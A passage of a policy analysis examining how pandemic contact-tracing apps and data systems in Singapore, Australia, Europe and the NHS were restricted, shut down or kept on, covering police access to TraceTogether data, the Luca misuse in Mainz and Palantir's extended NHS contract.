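Ministers defended police access mainly with examples. Shanmugam asked members to imagine how a murder victim's family would react if the police had chosen not to check a token that held information. Balakrishnan described detectives who find a token while searching for a kidnapped child, and said it would be untenable to "adopt a purist ideological stance" and refuse to check it, according to Malay Mail (2021).

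Singh expected TraceTogether to add little because the police already had cameras, forensic tools for phones and laptops, informants and witnesses. Judging the policy as a whole, he weighed that small gain against the risk that people would stop using the app properly, which would weaken contact tracing for everyone. In *TraceTogether and police investigations*, Giam (2021) said he had expected the government to rule out police use because allowing it would cause a public outcry.

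Singh seems to have been right about the gain. The single request produced nothing useful, and in April 2022 Shanmugam confirmed in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* (2022) that the police had not used the data in any investigation since. The power may still have had some value, because it was meant for rare cases and one might have come along later. But in nearly two years it had not helped solve a single crime, and the controversy over it had taken up a good deal of the government's time during a pandemic.

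### Did people stop using it?

The evidence of harm is weaker. Participation was 78% when the news broke and had passed 80% by 1 February, according to the ministry's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021). Balakrishnan told Parliament that 350 people had asked the government to delete their data over the previous month, while 390,000 had joined.

These figures make a mass withdrawal unlikely, but they include everyone who had downloaded the app or collected a token, whether or not they used it. Singh mentioned users who opened the app to enter a building and switched off Bluetooth once inside. He asked whether the government could count them, though he accepted that many might be saving their battery. Sign-ups are also a poor measure of trust when the government has made them a condition for easing restrictions.

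Reports of people turning against the app are mostly anecdotal. RSIS's *Some TraceTogether Users Upset with Govt’s Revelation on Police Access to Data* (2021) reproduces a news story about users who said they would use the app less. *Exploring the Drivers and Barriers to Uptake for Digital Contact Tracing* (2021) mentions many people who claimed to have deleted the app.

*The Roles of Trust in Government and Sense of Community* combined a two-wave survey in Singapore with interviews and found that people who trusted the government saw more benefit in TraceTogether and worried less about privacy. One interviewee, a 24-year-old woman who distrusted the government, brought up the backlash over police access. Her distrust may have predated the disclosure of that access, so her interview is not enough to conclude that the disclosure caused it.

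*Public Perception of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Tools* surveyed patients and their caregivers at two hospital clinics from July 2020 through February 2021, a period that includes the disclosure. But the survey was cross-sectional, so it did not follow the same people before and after the news, and the effect of the disclosure on use and trust remains unknown. Sign-ups still rose, but the effect may have been larger among people who kept the app but used it less.

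### A US survey on sharing and keeping data

*Contextual Acceptance of COVID-19 Mitigation Mobile Apps in the United States* (Feng, Stenger and Zhang, 2024) measured attitudes to pandemic app data more carefully. The February 2023 survey covered 674 people who resembled the US population in age, gender, and race or ethnicity. It used 60 short scenarios, each combining one of three kinds of data (test results, vaccination records or exposure status from contact tracing), one of ten recipients (such as employers, shops, airlines and health care providers) and one of two purposes (public health, or something specific such as entry to a venue).

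Each person saw ten randomly chosen scenarios and said, for each one, whether it was acceptable to share the data with the recipient and whether the recipient could then keep it.

Respondents found sharing acceptable or somewhat acceptable in 61.5% of the 6,740 answers. They were much less willing to let recipients keep the data:

| Could the recipient keep the data? | Share of answers |
|---|---|
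| No | 43.7% |
| Yes, for a limited time | 44.7% |
| Yes, however long | 11.6% |

Respondents accepted indefinite storage of exposure status, the data most like TraceTogether's, in only 9.6% of answers. The figure across all three kinds of data was 37.1% even for health care providers, the most trusted recipients. People's willingness to share depended far more on who received the data than on the kind of data or its purpose. The finding about purpose is less firm because the statistical model grouped all the specific purposes together.

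The survey did not cover Singapore, and the police were not among the ten data recipients it included. Its questions were also about hypothetical situations, and people may behave differently with a real app. It is mainly relevant to data retention, because it suggests that agreeing to share data in an emergency is quite different from agreeing to let someone keep it afterwards.

### What Singapore kept and what it repealed

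The Ministry of Health deleted the identifiable TraceTogether and SafeEntry data from its servers before the government stepped the systems down in February 2023, according to Mothership (2023). The systems closed permanently a year later. The police kept the murder-case data both times.

This departed from Balakrishnan's statement to Parliament in February 2021 that data used in an investigation would be deleted once the criminal and court proceedings were over. The government's later reason, a possible challenge to the conviction, is sensible, but such a challenge was just as foreseeable in 2021. It is also unclear what the police are keeping. Tan had said that they obtained no useful data, and the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's closing announcement described the material only as data "pertaining to a murder case".

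Keeping the data did not breach the 2021 law. The law required the deletion of data in the tracing systems and of any records that public bodies had taken from them for contact tracing, but not of copies that the police had taken for an investigation. A deletion rule that lists only the original system and its intended users can easily miss copies made for a second purpose.

The closing announcement did not mention an independent check of the deletion, whereas Australia's privacy regulator had assessed the deletion of that country's data. Techgoondu's *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency* (2024) called for an audit and noted that about 10 million tourists also had to use the two systems.

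In March 2024 the government moved to repeal the legal restrictions on police use. In *Speech by Mr Ong Ye Kung, Minister for Health*, Ong (2024) argued that they were no longer needed because the data were gone, and that they were bound to be obsolete by the next pandemic. He mentioned the murder-case data but did not explain what would restrict their use after the repeal. He said that if a future pandemic required another such tool, the government would return to Parliament to pass legislation "if necessary".

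The general power in section 20 remains, so without a new law the police could demand data from the next tracing app on the same terms as in 2020.

The bill that repealed this safeguard also made some emergency powers permanent. Singapore's temporary Covid-19 law had allowed the health minister to restrict movement and gatherings, and those powers were due to expire in April 2024. The bill transferred them to the Infectious Diseases Act, for use whenever the minister declares a "public health threat". A declaration lasts up to 90 days, but the minister can extend it, and Parliament can annul it. There is a good case for having such powers ready before the next outbreak. There is the same case for having the limits on police access ready, because they would reassure people most if they were already in force when the government asked them to install an app.

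The episode came up again in January 2026, when Parliament debated a bill to let public bodies share data with private companies. Tiong (2026), in *Speech by Kenneth Tiong on the Public Sector (Governance) (Amendment) Bill*, supported the bill but warned that it could repeat TraceTogether's failure of transparency on a larger scale. He asked the government to publish a register of every direction to share data with a private entity, listing the recipient, purpose and duration of each, and to commit to a public review within five years.

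## Contact-tracing apps in Australia and Europe

Australia restricted the use of its contact-tracing data by law from the start, whereas Singapore did so only after the public learned about police access. The Australian government issued an emergency order just before COVIDSafe's launch in April 2020, and Parliament replaced the order with an Act three weeks later. The Act also set out how the app would end, which makes COVIDSafe a good test of whether a government can plan the end of an emergency system in advance. Many European governments relied more on software that collected very little data.

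### What the Australian law allowed

COVIDSafe worked much like TraceTogether. It kept a list of encounters on the user's phone for up to 21 days, and a user who tested positive could agree to upload the list to a central database, the National COVIDSafe Data Store. Under the Parliament of Australia's *Privacy Amendment (Public Health Contact Information) Act 2020* (2020), people could collect, use or disclose the data only for a few purposes:

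- contact tracing by state and territory health staff
- running and securing the app and the data store
- enforcing the Act itself, including checks by the privacy regulator
- counting registrations without identifying anyone
- confirming that the right data were being deleted when a user asked for deletion

Any other use was a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, a fine or both. Technology Decisions' *AGD releases draft COVIDSafe privacy laws* gives the maximum fine as A$63,000. The same penalties applied to anyone who decrypted the data on a phone, uploaded them without consent or required another person to use the app. Employers could not punish workers for refusing to use it, and shops could not turn customers away for the same reason. COVIDSafe therefore could not lawfully become a pass for entering buildings, which China's health codes had become.

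The Act overrode any other Australian law that would have permitted a banned use, and a later Act could restore such a use only if it did so expressly. Police therefore could not use a general power to demand the data, as Singapore's police had done. The Act also barred law enforcement and intelligence agencies from running the data store.

An agency that accidentally picked up COVIDSafe data while lawfully copying the contents of a phone committed no offence if it left those data alone and deleted them as soon as practicable after noticing them. It could still use the rest of what it had copied as evidence.

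The Act had no expiry date. Instead, the health minister had to declare an end date once satisfied that the app was either no longer needed or no longer likely to be effective against Covid-19. The minister first had to consult the chief medical officer or a national committee of health officials, and either could also recommend closure. The second ground was sensible because it allowed the app to be closed if it failed during the pandemic.

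After the end date, the health department had to stop collecting data, withdraw the app, delete everything in the data store and tell the minister, the regulator and the users that it had done so. The special rules would lapse 90 days after the end date. Almost every step followed automatically from the minister's declaration, but the minister had no deadline for making it.

### A year of disuse, then a quick shutdown

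Health minister Mark Butler made the declaration in mid-2022. By then nobody had uploaded any data for more than a year, according to his press release, *Failed COVIDSafe app deleted* (Department of Health and Aged Care).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | A user uploaded data for the last time |
| January 2022 | State and territory authorities last accessed the data store |
| 16 August 2022 | Collection ended and the department withdrew the app |
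| 30 September 2022 | The department deleted the data store and its backups |
| 14 November 2022 | The Act's special rules lapsed |

The shutdown itself was thorough. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the national privacy regulator, describes it in its *COVIDSafe assessment 5* (2022). On 16 August the department cut the connection between users' phones and the data store and closed the portal that health officials had used. It also released what it called a "dead" version of the app, which only told people that it was no longer in use and that they should uninstall it. Older versions still looked active but could no longer send anything to the government.

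The Act required the department to notify users after deleting the data, but the deleted data included the details it needed to contact them. The department sent about 3.3 million notifications to phones before the deletion, and afterwards it could only update its websites.

The app had found very few people. The Department of Health and Aged Care reported that over 7.9 million people registered but only 792 uploaded their data, which identified 2,829 potential close contacts. Butler said that the app had cost more than A$21 million and had found only 17 contacts and two positive cases that human contact tracers had missed. He was attacking the previous government, so he had reason to choose the least flattering figures, but the department's count of uploads also suggests that hardly anyone used the app for its purpose.

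It is hard to see why the app was still "likely to be effective" in early 2022, when no state was using it. Closing it would have meant admitting that it had failed. Labor won the election in May 2022, and Butler, who could blame his opponents for the failure, closed the app within three months. This suggests that the change of government determined the timing at least as much as the Act did. The delay also wasted a modest amount of money. InnovationAus' *Controversial COVIDSafe app is finally scrapped* puts the running cost at about A$60,000 a month, or roughly A$900,000 for the 15 months after the last upload.

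The Act required the health minister to report to Parliament on the app's effectiveness every six months, which might have brought the decision forward. But the government missed the deadline for the first report. iTnews' *Govt forced to release overdue COVIDSafe report* describes how the government released a heavily redacted evaluation about a year after the period it covered, and only because the Canberra Times had made a freedom of information request. Parliament therefore lacked the evidence it needed to ask why the app was still running.

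### What the overseers checked

The department reported full compliance to Parliament, but the OAIC found that it had only partly complied with the duty to notify users. The department had stopped collection and deleted the data properly, but it had not told users outside the "dead" app that their data could no longer be collected. The OAIC considered this a low risk, and the department corrected its website.

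The department kept some aggregated statistics because Australia's archives law forbids officials from destroying government records unless another law requires it. Before deleting anything, the department took legal advice on which records each law covered.

Copies outside the national data store were a bigger gap. The OAIC's *COVIDSafe Report May–November 2022* (2022) documents that three state and territory health authorities had accessed the app's data and copied some of it into their own paper or electronic records. The regulator found that the authorities were following the Act's data-handling rules, but it listed these records among the privacy risks. The duty to delete everything at the end applied only to the national data store, and the OAIC's final assessment examined only the health department's duties, not the states' records. The Act's criminal offences also lapsed in November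 2022, so any copies still in state records after that lost their special protection, much as Singapore's murder-case data did when Parliament repealed the limits on police use.

The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, an independent watchdog, separately reviewed six intelligence agencies. The first review found that agencies had collected some COVIDSafe data incidentally while lawfully collecting other data. A spokesperson said this could happen when agencies executed warrants, according to iTnews' *COVIDSafe data 'incidentally' collected by intelligence agencies in first six months*. The OAIC's *Final COVIDSafe Report November 2021 May 2022* describes a later review that also found incidental collection. Neither these reviews nor the last one, in November 2022, found evidence that any agency had decrypted, accessed or used the data.

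The OAIC also received no complaints or reports of data breaches throughout the program (OAIC, 2022). This is weaker evidence than the Inspector-General's, because people whose data an agency had collected would probably never have known about it. The Inspector-General's reviews did not cover ordinary police forces.

### Apple and Google's design

Apple and Google, whose software runs on nearly all smartphones, offered health authorities a different way to build an app. A phone using their exposure notification system broadcasts a random identifier over Bluetooth and replaces it every 10 to 20 minutes, according to Google's *Exposure Notification FAQ v1.1*. Nearby phones store the identifiers they receive. If a user tests positive and agrees to report it, the app publishes the phone's random keys.

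Each of the other phones periodically checks the published keys against its own list and warns its owner if it finds a match, as Google's *Exposure Notifications* explains. The health authority does not learn who received a warning unless that person gets in touch.

COVIDSafe's server received a list of the people an infected user had met. In the Apple–Google system, the server received only random keys from infected users, and the records of who met whom stayed on millions of separate phones as numbers without names or places. A detective who seized one of these phones could not identify the owner's contacts without keys from other people's phones. Officials therefore had much less data to repurpose, regardless of what the law allowed.

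The protection covered only the record of encounters. A health authority could still ask users for a phone number or add other functions to its app. The design also kept health officials from getting information they would have liked, such as how many people who received warnings were infected.

Users could switch the system off in their phone's settings, and health authorities could shut down their own apps. Apple and Google promised to disable the system region by region once it was no longer needed. In the United States, state authorities turned off the alerts after the public health emergency expired in 2023, according to Engadget's *Most states halt use of Google and Apple's COVID-19 exposure notification system*.

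Besides controlling the system's closure, the companies decided what a government's app could do in the background on a phone. Apps that did not use their system had to stay open on the screen and quickly drained the battery. France spent heavily trying to solve these problems for its own centralised app and mostly failed. The two companies' policies did limit function creep, but no parliament had voted on them and the companies could have changed them.

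The NHS COVID-19 app, which used the Apple–Google system in England and Wales, closed on 27 April 2023, eight days before the World Health Organization declared the international emergency over. The Ada Lovelace Institute found indications that the app had been effective, so it is a better example than COVIDSafe of a government ending a tool that had worked. Because the system never built a central list of people's contacts, the health authorities did not have to delete one or decide who could keep a copy. The NHS's separate data platform continued after the app closed.

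### Apps that stayed on in Europe

Apps that collect little data can still outlast their usefulness. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe, a network of rights groups, examined this in October 2021, when most European apps had been running for more than a year. Its study, *Do EU Governments Continue To Operate Contact Tracing Apps Illegitimately?* (Cronin, Izdebski and colleagues, 2021), covered ten EU countries. Researchers in each country studied public documents, and the project encouraged them to also send freedom of information requests. Some suggested questions covered the number of active users, positive results uploaded, and people who isolated or took a test after a warning. Others covered whether the government had a clear plan for ending the app, and on what conditions.

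Governments typically planned to keep their apps running until at least the "end of the pandemic" without evaluating whether they worked or what social effects they had. Cronin and colleagues thought it plausible that most of the apps had little or no effect on the spread of the virus. In Spain, for example, users entered only about 7% of the codes that would have let them warn their contacts. In Italy, the authorities often issued the codes too late to be useful.

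"Illegitimately" in the title refers to principles of good governance, such as accountability and efficient spending, not to a finding that the apps broke the law. Cronin and colleagues also infer that governments kept the apps going in the hope that people would forget their failure. Governments made no visible effort to revive the apps when tourism resumed in the summer of 2021, which fits this inference, but ministers unsure about the next wave might have done the same. The evidence that evaluations were missing is firmer, though some governments answered more fully than others. The operator of Hungary's app did not answer, because it did not accept that it was responsible for the app's data.

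When governments explained the lack of evaluation, they usually said that their apps' privacy protections made it difficult. This explanation has some merit, because officials who receive very little data about an app's users have little evidence of its results. But Germany managed to study its official app, Corona-Warn-App, by asking users to donate data and answer surveys. Privacy protections that prevent function creep can therefore also help an app persist, unless someone plans the evaluation in advance.

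Two other countries in the study tried more intrusive measures:

- Slovenia made its app a condition for travelling between municipalities for a few weeks in late 2020, although EU guidance said that such apps should be voluntary.
- Bulgaria's app, ViruSafe, could track users' locations by GPS and stored data in a central registry. Its terms allowed the health ministry to share personal data with "competent authorities", and no specific law governed the app. Only 63,577 people downloaded it in almost six months, and Cronin and colleagues found no reported misuse.

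Bulgaria also let police obtain phone location data from telecom companies to enforce quarantine, without a court order or a clear time limit. The Constitutional Court struck down this power in November 2020 by ten votes to two, a rare example of a court ending an emergency surveillance measure during the emergency.

The Ada Lovelace Institute later drew similar lessons, recommending that governments define success, evaluate a tool from the start and pass clear laws on permitted uses and on remedies for misuse. It also considered clear "sunset mechanisms" essential for deciding when a tool is no longer needed. These recommendations depend on one another. For example, Australia's law let a minister close an ineffective app, but that power was of little use while the evidence that the app was ineffective was late or redacted.

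### Luca and the police in Mainz

Germany had a second widely used app besides Corona-Warn-App, called Luca, which belonged to a private company, culture4life. German states signed contracts to use it. People entered their name, address and phone number, scanned a code when they arrived at a restaurant or event, and checked out when they left. If a guest later tested positive, the health office could find the others who had been there.

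Luca therefore recorded named people at a known place and time, which the Apple–Google system did not. No one could decrypt the data unless both the venue and the local health office consented, according to DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022). Germany's Infection Protection Act also expressly banned using the data for anything except contact tracing.

On the night of 29 November 2021, a man suffered a fatal head injury outside a pub in Mainz, the capital of Rhineland-Palatinate. To find witnesses, police asked the local health office for Luca's list of guests, with the agreement of the public prosecutor's office. *Germany's Covid tracing app data used illegally by police* (Murphy, 2022) reports that the health office simulated an infection at the pub to obtain the list. If so, the second key offered little protection, because a pub owner who hears of an infection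 has good reason to consent.

Early reports said the police had received the details of 21 people. The state data protection commissioner later established that the list had 48 names and that officers had also copied 21 paper contact forms from the pub. After obtaining these details, the police contacted some of the guests. The commissioner's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz 2022* (LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz, 2023), concludes that the use of both the app data and the paper forms was unlawful.

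In LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft* (2022), the commissioner, Dieter Kugelmann, said he was especially worried that the prosecutors and the health office had either not known about the ban or ignored it. He lodged a formal objection with the state's justice ministry, and the chief prosecutor's office in Koblenz reminded prosecutors of the law. The Local reported that the Mainz prosecutors apologised to the people concerned.

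Police interest in the data was predictable. Science Media Center's *Luca-App* quoted an expert in 2021 who said the app's data might attract the security authorities, because Bavarian police had used paper contact lists in unrelated investigations in summer 2020. Culture4life said it frequently received requests from law enforcement and routinely refused them. This suggests that the legal ban and the encryption prevented some misuse, and in January 2022 DW knew of no other case in which police had obtained Luca data. But the safeguards also depended on the health office refusing, and its staff could open the data whenever they said there was an infection.

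Apple and Google's system could not have produced such a list. 9to5Mac's *Contact tracing app data misused by police* (2022) makes this comparison and notes that the system does not track locations. Germany's experience is a fairly direct test of the two approaches because the police and the law were the same for both apps. A ban on misuse failed at least once for an app that held names and places, while the Bluetooth system had no such list for the police to request.

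Rhineland-Palatinate dropped its general requirement to record visitors' contact details in spring 2022 and cancelled its contract with Luca's operators. The commissioner expected no more incidents like the one in Mainz, but he received a few reports that businesses might be using contact details collected during the pandemic for advertising. He told the businesses that this was not allowed and that they had to delete the data.

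In 2022 Luca's owners turned it into an app for paying in restaurants. When a government cancels its contract for a private product, the company keeps the software, the brand and its relationships with customers. Payments need not involve the old check-in records, so this change is much less troubling than what happened in Mainz. It is still function creep in the broad sense, because people had installed Luca to help trace infections and public contracts had helped to build its network of venues.

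### Did design end the apps, or disuse?

Low use made the apps easier to close, but it was not enough to get them closed. COVIDSafe ran for 15 months after its last upload, and several European governments kept apps that few people used. An unused app causes a minister little trouble, while closing it invites questions about what it cost. Governments still need a reason to close one, such as a change of government or the end of an official emergency.

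The Act seems to have influenced how COVIDSafe ended more than when. Without it, the Australian government could have withdrawn the app and kept its database of millions of people's registration details. The Act required deletion and made the department answer to a regulator, which even checked the wording of its notices. Hungary's government quietly abandoned its app, and outsiders could not get answers to basic questions about the data.

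Technical design affected misuse most clearly, because it limited what anyone could obtain from the system. It had less influence on how long an app kept running. The companies or a health authority could easily shut down the Apple–Google system, but its design did not specify when they should.

It is also unclear whether the way Australia ended COVIDSafe would have worked for a tool people relied on. No state health authority had used the app for months when Butler closed it, so nobody lost anything they needed. Even under the same law, a minister would face much stronger resistance to closing a system staff used every day.

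## Palantir's pandemic contract with the NHS

Hospital staff across England use Palantir's software every day, so removing it would be much harder than closing COVIDSafe. The US company, which started out in intelligence and military work, first helped the National Health Service (NHS) in March 2020 for a fee of £1. It now leads a contract worth up to £330 million, which the government decided in November 2026 to keep until 2029. The system stayed in use after the pandemic through a series of contracts, not an emergency law. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, signed or extended a contract at each step, usually for a sensible reason.

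### From £1 to £330 million

Digital Health News sets out the sequence of contracts, and NHS England's *Procurement* explains the purpose of the last two:

| Date | Value | Length | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | £1 | Three months | Help plan the response to Covid-19, including protective equipment and vaccines |
| July 2020 | About £1 million | About five months, until the next deal | Continue the pandemic work |
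| December 2020 | £23 million | Two years | Continue the pandemic work, though critics said it went further |
| June 2023 | £25 million | 12 months | Keep the pandemic products running and move them to the next supplier |
| November 2023 | Up to £330 million | Up to seven years | Connect health data across hospitals and local health bodies |

Louis Mosley, who leads Palantir's business in Britain and Europe, described the first deal to MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). In February 2020 the government invited technology companies to Downing Street and read out a list of needs, including "aggregating data". Palantir offered to do this for free, and charged £1 only because it had to be on a payment system before the contract could start.

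Mosley called the deal a three-month trial and compared it to a newspaper subscription that begins with a few free issues. Chi Onwurah, who chaired the hearing, replied that this way of buying can discriminate against smaller companies that cannot afford to work for free. Cancelling is also harder for a health service than for a newspaper subscriber, because a service that has organised its vaccine planning around a program has to rebuild that planning when it gives up the program.

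The December 2020 contract led to a lawsuit. The news site openDemocracy, with help from the legal campaign group Foxglove, argued in 2021 that the contract extended beyond Covid-19 to "Brexit, general business planning and much more", and that the NHS therefore needed a new data protection impact assessment, a document that sets out how an organisation will use personal data and the risks involved. Foxglove reported at the time that the government had conceded. Foxglove's Hegarty (2026) counts the case as a success in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*.

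Palantir's software was still running the NHS's pandemic products two years after the concession. The claim was about whether officials had properly assessed the new uses, so winning it could force them to do an assessment but was unlikely to end the company's role.

NHS England published the £25 million transition contract in June 2023, two months after the NHS contact-tracing app closed. It said the contract would avoid a gap in service while the products moved to whichever supplier won the next tender. The pandemic had ended by then, but NHS England was still paying to run the pandemic system because switching it off would have disrupted other work.

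### What the data store did and what came after it

The NHS COVID-19 data store combined information from separate health systems, and officials used Palantir's Foundry software to analyse it. Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, said in the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that the pandemic had made it possible to get a better national picture of the data.

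The NHS expanded its use of Foundry before it had a new platform. By June 2023, the products built for the pandemic also supported "elective recovery", the effort to reduce the backlog of planned operations. In late 2022, hospital sources told Digital Health News that NHS England officials were strongly encouraging them to adopt Foundry for other pilot projects. One pilot, at Chelsea and Westminster hospital trust in London, tracked patients with suspected gynaecological cancers, and supporters said it cut the average wait for a first appointment by two days.

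The Federated Data Platform, which began in March 2024, is a more ambitious system. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026), a briefing for MPs, describes it as an overlay that connects an organisation's existing datasets without copying everything into one central database. Each hospital trust and integrated care board (the body that plans and pays for health services in an area) has its own version, and NHS England runs a national one. Staff use the platform to manage waiting lists, schedule operations and plan discharges, and some of their decisions go back into the hospital's older systems.

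The platform includes AI tools, according to the Department of Health and Social Care (2026), but it mainly helps staff make decisions. It is therefore better evidence about dependence on a supplier than about AI agents that act on their own.

NHS England has described the products that moved from the old system to the new one only as "critical products" for Covid-19 and elective recovery. Vaccination is the clearest link between the two systems. Ayub Bhayat, NHS England's director of data and analytics, told MPs that the Covid-19 vaccination programme now runs on the new platform, along with programmes for flu, monkeypox, meningitis B and measles, mumps and rubella.

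### What carried over and what was new

The Federated Data Platform kept the same supplier and software, Palantir's Foundry. Some working habits also carried over, because hospitals that had tried Foundry in pilots already knew how to use it. But the NHS also made real changes, and it would be unfair to treat the £330 million contract as merely a renamed version of the £1 deal.

The main change was an open tender, which NHS England launched in January 2023. Any eligible supplier could bid, and several assessors judged the bids against set criteria, according to NHS England's *Contract explainer*. A British consortium said in April that it had been unsuccessful. By September, only two groups reportedly remained: Palantir with Accenture, and the data company Quantexa with IBM.

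Critics thought Palantir had too large a head start. Digital Health News wrote that the transition contract, which NHS England awarded in the middle of the tender, "merely deepened the air of inevitability". In October, a month before NHS England chose the winner, one of its senior officials asked medical directors at the pilot hospitals to sign a letter supporting the project. None of this shows that the assessors were biased, but Palantir had spent three years learning how the NHS's data worked, and even a fair tender could not give its rivals the same experience.

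The new contract also set stricter written rules. Palantir may process data only as its NHS users direct. It may not sell the data, even in anonymised form, or use them to develop its own products, for example by training an AI model. All storage and processing must take place in the United Kingdom.

These rules depend partly on who can access the data. At the June 2026 hearing, Martin Wrigley, an MP, cited a Financial Times report about the area where data pass from hospitals to the national platform. He said NHS England had stopped requiring permission for each project there and had given engineers, including Palantir's, administrator access to data that identified patients. The National Data Guardian, an independent adviser on the use of patient data, had raised concerns.

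Preet Kaur Gill, then the responsible minister, apologised for an error in the impact assessment, which had mentioned only NHS staff when other authorised users and support staff also had access. She said that nobody had access without a legitimate purpose and that all access was time-limited. Bhayat added that outside contractors had to renew their access every three months and that a separate team in NHS England audited the logs. These safeguards are worthwhile, but an engineer can finish a task in a day and still have access for the rest of the three months, and the auditors work for the organisation they are auditing.

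Koops's strict definition of function creep fits the growth in uses of the Covid-19 system during the pandemic contracts better than it fits the Federated Data Platform. Officials added uses to the Covid-19 system, and some of these came to public attention only through a lawsuit. The platform was announced openly, and campaigners, doctors and MPs argued about it before and after the contract was awarded. It is still mission creep in the broader sense, because a supplier and software brought in for an emergency became part of the ordinary running of hospitals.

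### Does the platform help patients?

The argument for keeping the platform is that it helps patients. Gill told MPs that 139 trusts were using it, 170 had signed up, and it had helped 100,000 patients to have procedures. Bhayat said that 94,000 patients had benefited from its cancer tools. An earlier minister had estimated that its benefits could reach £2.4 billion over time. Mosley argued that Palantir's software would make treatment "quicker and more effective", and accused the British Medical Association, which opposes the company's role, of putting ideology before patients.

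Critics mostly dispute whether the platform caused the improvements:

- Scobie said that nobody could be sure of the benefits without a proper evaluation of what would have happened anyway.
- Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer of NHS Greater Manchester, explained that hospitals can quickly shorten a waiting list by removing people who have died, have already had treatment or no longer need it. The patients who remain do not necessarily get treatment any sooner.
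- Wrigley cited an article in the British Medical Journal about Chelsea and Westminster, the programme's best-known success. The hospital was comparing its performance with the period just after the pandemic, when any hospital would have had a good chance of improving.
- Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026) mentions reports that dozens of the hospitals said to be benefiting were not using the platform at all.

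NHS England has acknowledged a lack of evidence for the claimed benefits, according to Healthcare Management's *Government urged to drop Palantir's Federated Data Platform*.

Foxglove's investigation found that a third of the trusts using the platform's tools were carrying out fewer operations than before they started. This usefully corrects the national totals, but it has the same weakness as the government's figures, because a hospital's operations can fall for reasons unrelated to software. Hennessy's account seems the most balanced. He said that organisations that had relied on spreadsheets and paper were gaining from the platform, while some with good systems of their own were gaining little.

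An independent evaluation should eventually settle some of this. NHS England gave the work to a team from Imperial College London in February 2026, almost two years after the platform started, and the final report is due in 2029, according to Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir’s NHS data platform contract in 2029, not now*. Ministers therefore had to choose without the results. Ben Coleman, an MP on the health committee, asked whether the late date meant officials had already decided to keep Palantir. Scobie suspected that the evaluation contract had taken longer to award than planned, and Bhayat denied that anyone had assumed an extension.

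### The decision of November 2026

NHS England had committed to only three years. The first term of the contract ends in March 2027, although MPs and newspapers usually say February. The government could then extend it by two years and then twice by one year, up to 2031.

Gill agreed with Coleman that the contract would end in 2027 unless the government chose to extend it. On paper, the 2027 date therefore worked much like a sunset clause, although people often call it a break clause. If the government did not want an extension, it had to tell Palantir by December 2026, 90 days ahead.

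Two parliamentary committees wanted the contract to end. Pulse Today reported that in June 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee urged the government to commit to leaving the contract in February 2027 and either build a replacement in-house or get one from a British-owned company. In July the Health and Social Care Committee wrote to Gill about public and professional mistrust of the platform and the weak evidence for its benefits. It argued that other tools could do the same or similar work.

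In early November the Financial Times reported that a government review had found it would be too disruptive to replace Palantir within four months. On 16 November James Frith, a health minister, told MPs that the contract would run for two more years, until 2029, and that the government would start looking for a replacement in the second half of 2027. Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and said that the NHS should avoid "being locked into any single technology". He did not say whether Palantir could bid again.

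Palantir said the decision was "good news for patients and for the NHS". The Doctors’ Association UK's *Palantir* (2026) called it a missed opportunity.

### Why the NHS could not easily leave

The finding about four months is probably correct, but it reflects the government's timetable more than the software. Officials had known since 2023 when the first term would end. They planned to finish their review of the contract in early autumn 2026, and the previous procurement had taken more than 15 months. Coleman asked Bhayat several times in June whether a new supplier could be in place by March if the government decided to leave, and Bhayat had no answer. By the time officials reported on their review, the only options they could find practical were Palantir or a service with no supplier.

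Foxglove disputes that these were the only choices. Hegarty (2026), in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract*, says the contract requires Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after it ends, so that services can continue during the move. If that is right, the government could have ended the contract in March 2027 and still used the platform until March 2029, when the extension is now due to end. Palantir would have spent those two years helping the NHS to leave, whereas the extension lets it expand the platform. According to Foxglove, Palantir's chief lobbyist told MPs that the company would use the time to improve its position for future contracts.

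Rob Thompson, the chief digital officer of the health department and NHS England, argued against this. He said that an exit could take one to three years, and that the NHS would have to stop developing the platform, and so gain no new benefits, while its replacement caught up. That is a real loss if the benefits are as large as ministers believe. But Thompson also said that officials could work out the risks of a move only after they had decided to leave, run a procurement and chosen a winner. This is circular, because ministers will not decide to leave until they know that patients will be safe.

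It is harder to judge how far the software itself creates lock-in. NHS England owns the common data model, which describes things such as patients, beds and appointments in the same way across the country. It also owns the products its staff have built, and it can export its data at any time. Mosley told MPs that the technical risk of lock-in was "extremely low". But he accepted under questioning that a departing customer would have to replace the connections between Foundry and the hospitals' older systems. He also said that if a service became essential to the government, "arguably that creates a form of dependency".

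Hennessy compared the platform to a bank vault with a safety deposit box for each hospital. A hospital can move the contents of its box to another supplier, but it loses some of the tools it used to build them. Leaving would be hardest for organisations that had little technology before, because they have no older system to go back to. It would probably also harm them the most, because they have gained the most from the platform.

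The NHS also depends on its supplier's knowledge. Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, said the supplier will have learned a great deal about how hospitals work and what they need from their data. NHS England says it has built up its own engineering skills to reduce its reliance on suppliers. But the government has been cutting jobs at NHS England and the integrated care boards, and Hennessy said the service had already lost digital experts it needed because of these cuts.

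Other parts of government have left Palantir. Gill mentioned the Homes for Ukraine scheme, and Mosley described a Cabinet Office system for tracking goods across the border after Brexit. When that contract expired, the system's data and code moved elsewhere. Mosley believed that this went "seamlessly", though Wrigley had heard that Palantir resisted the closure. Both systems did a much narrower job than the NHS platform. Mosley himself said the border problem had also become less important by the time the contract ended, so that system was more like COVIDSafe than a program that schedules operations.

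Greater Manchester is a partial test of whether the NHS could use an alternative to Palantir. Its integrated care board uses its own platform, which Hennessy said could do everything Palantir's did for a board and also included data from family doctors. But the area's hospitals use the Federated Data Platform, and Thompson said most hospitals in the country had nothing as good. Shadbolt thought British companies had the talent to build an equivalent, but that assembling a group of them would take time.

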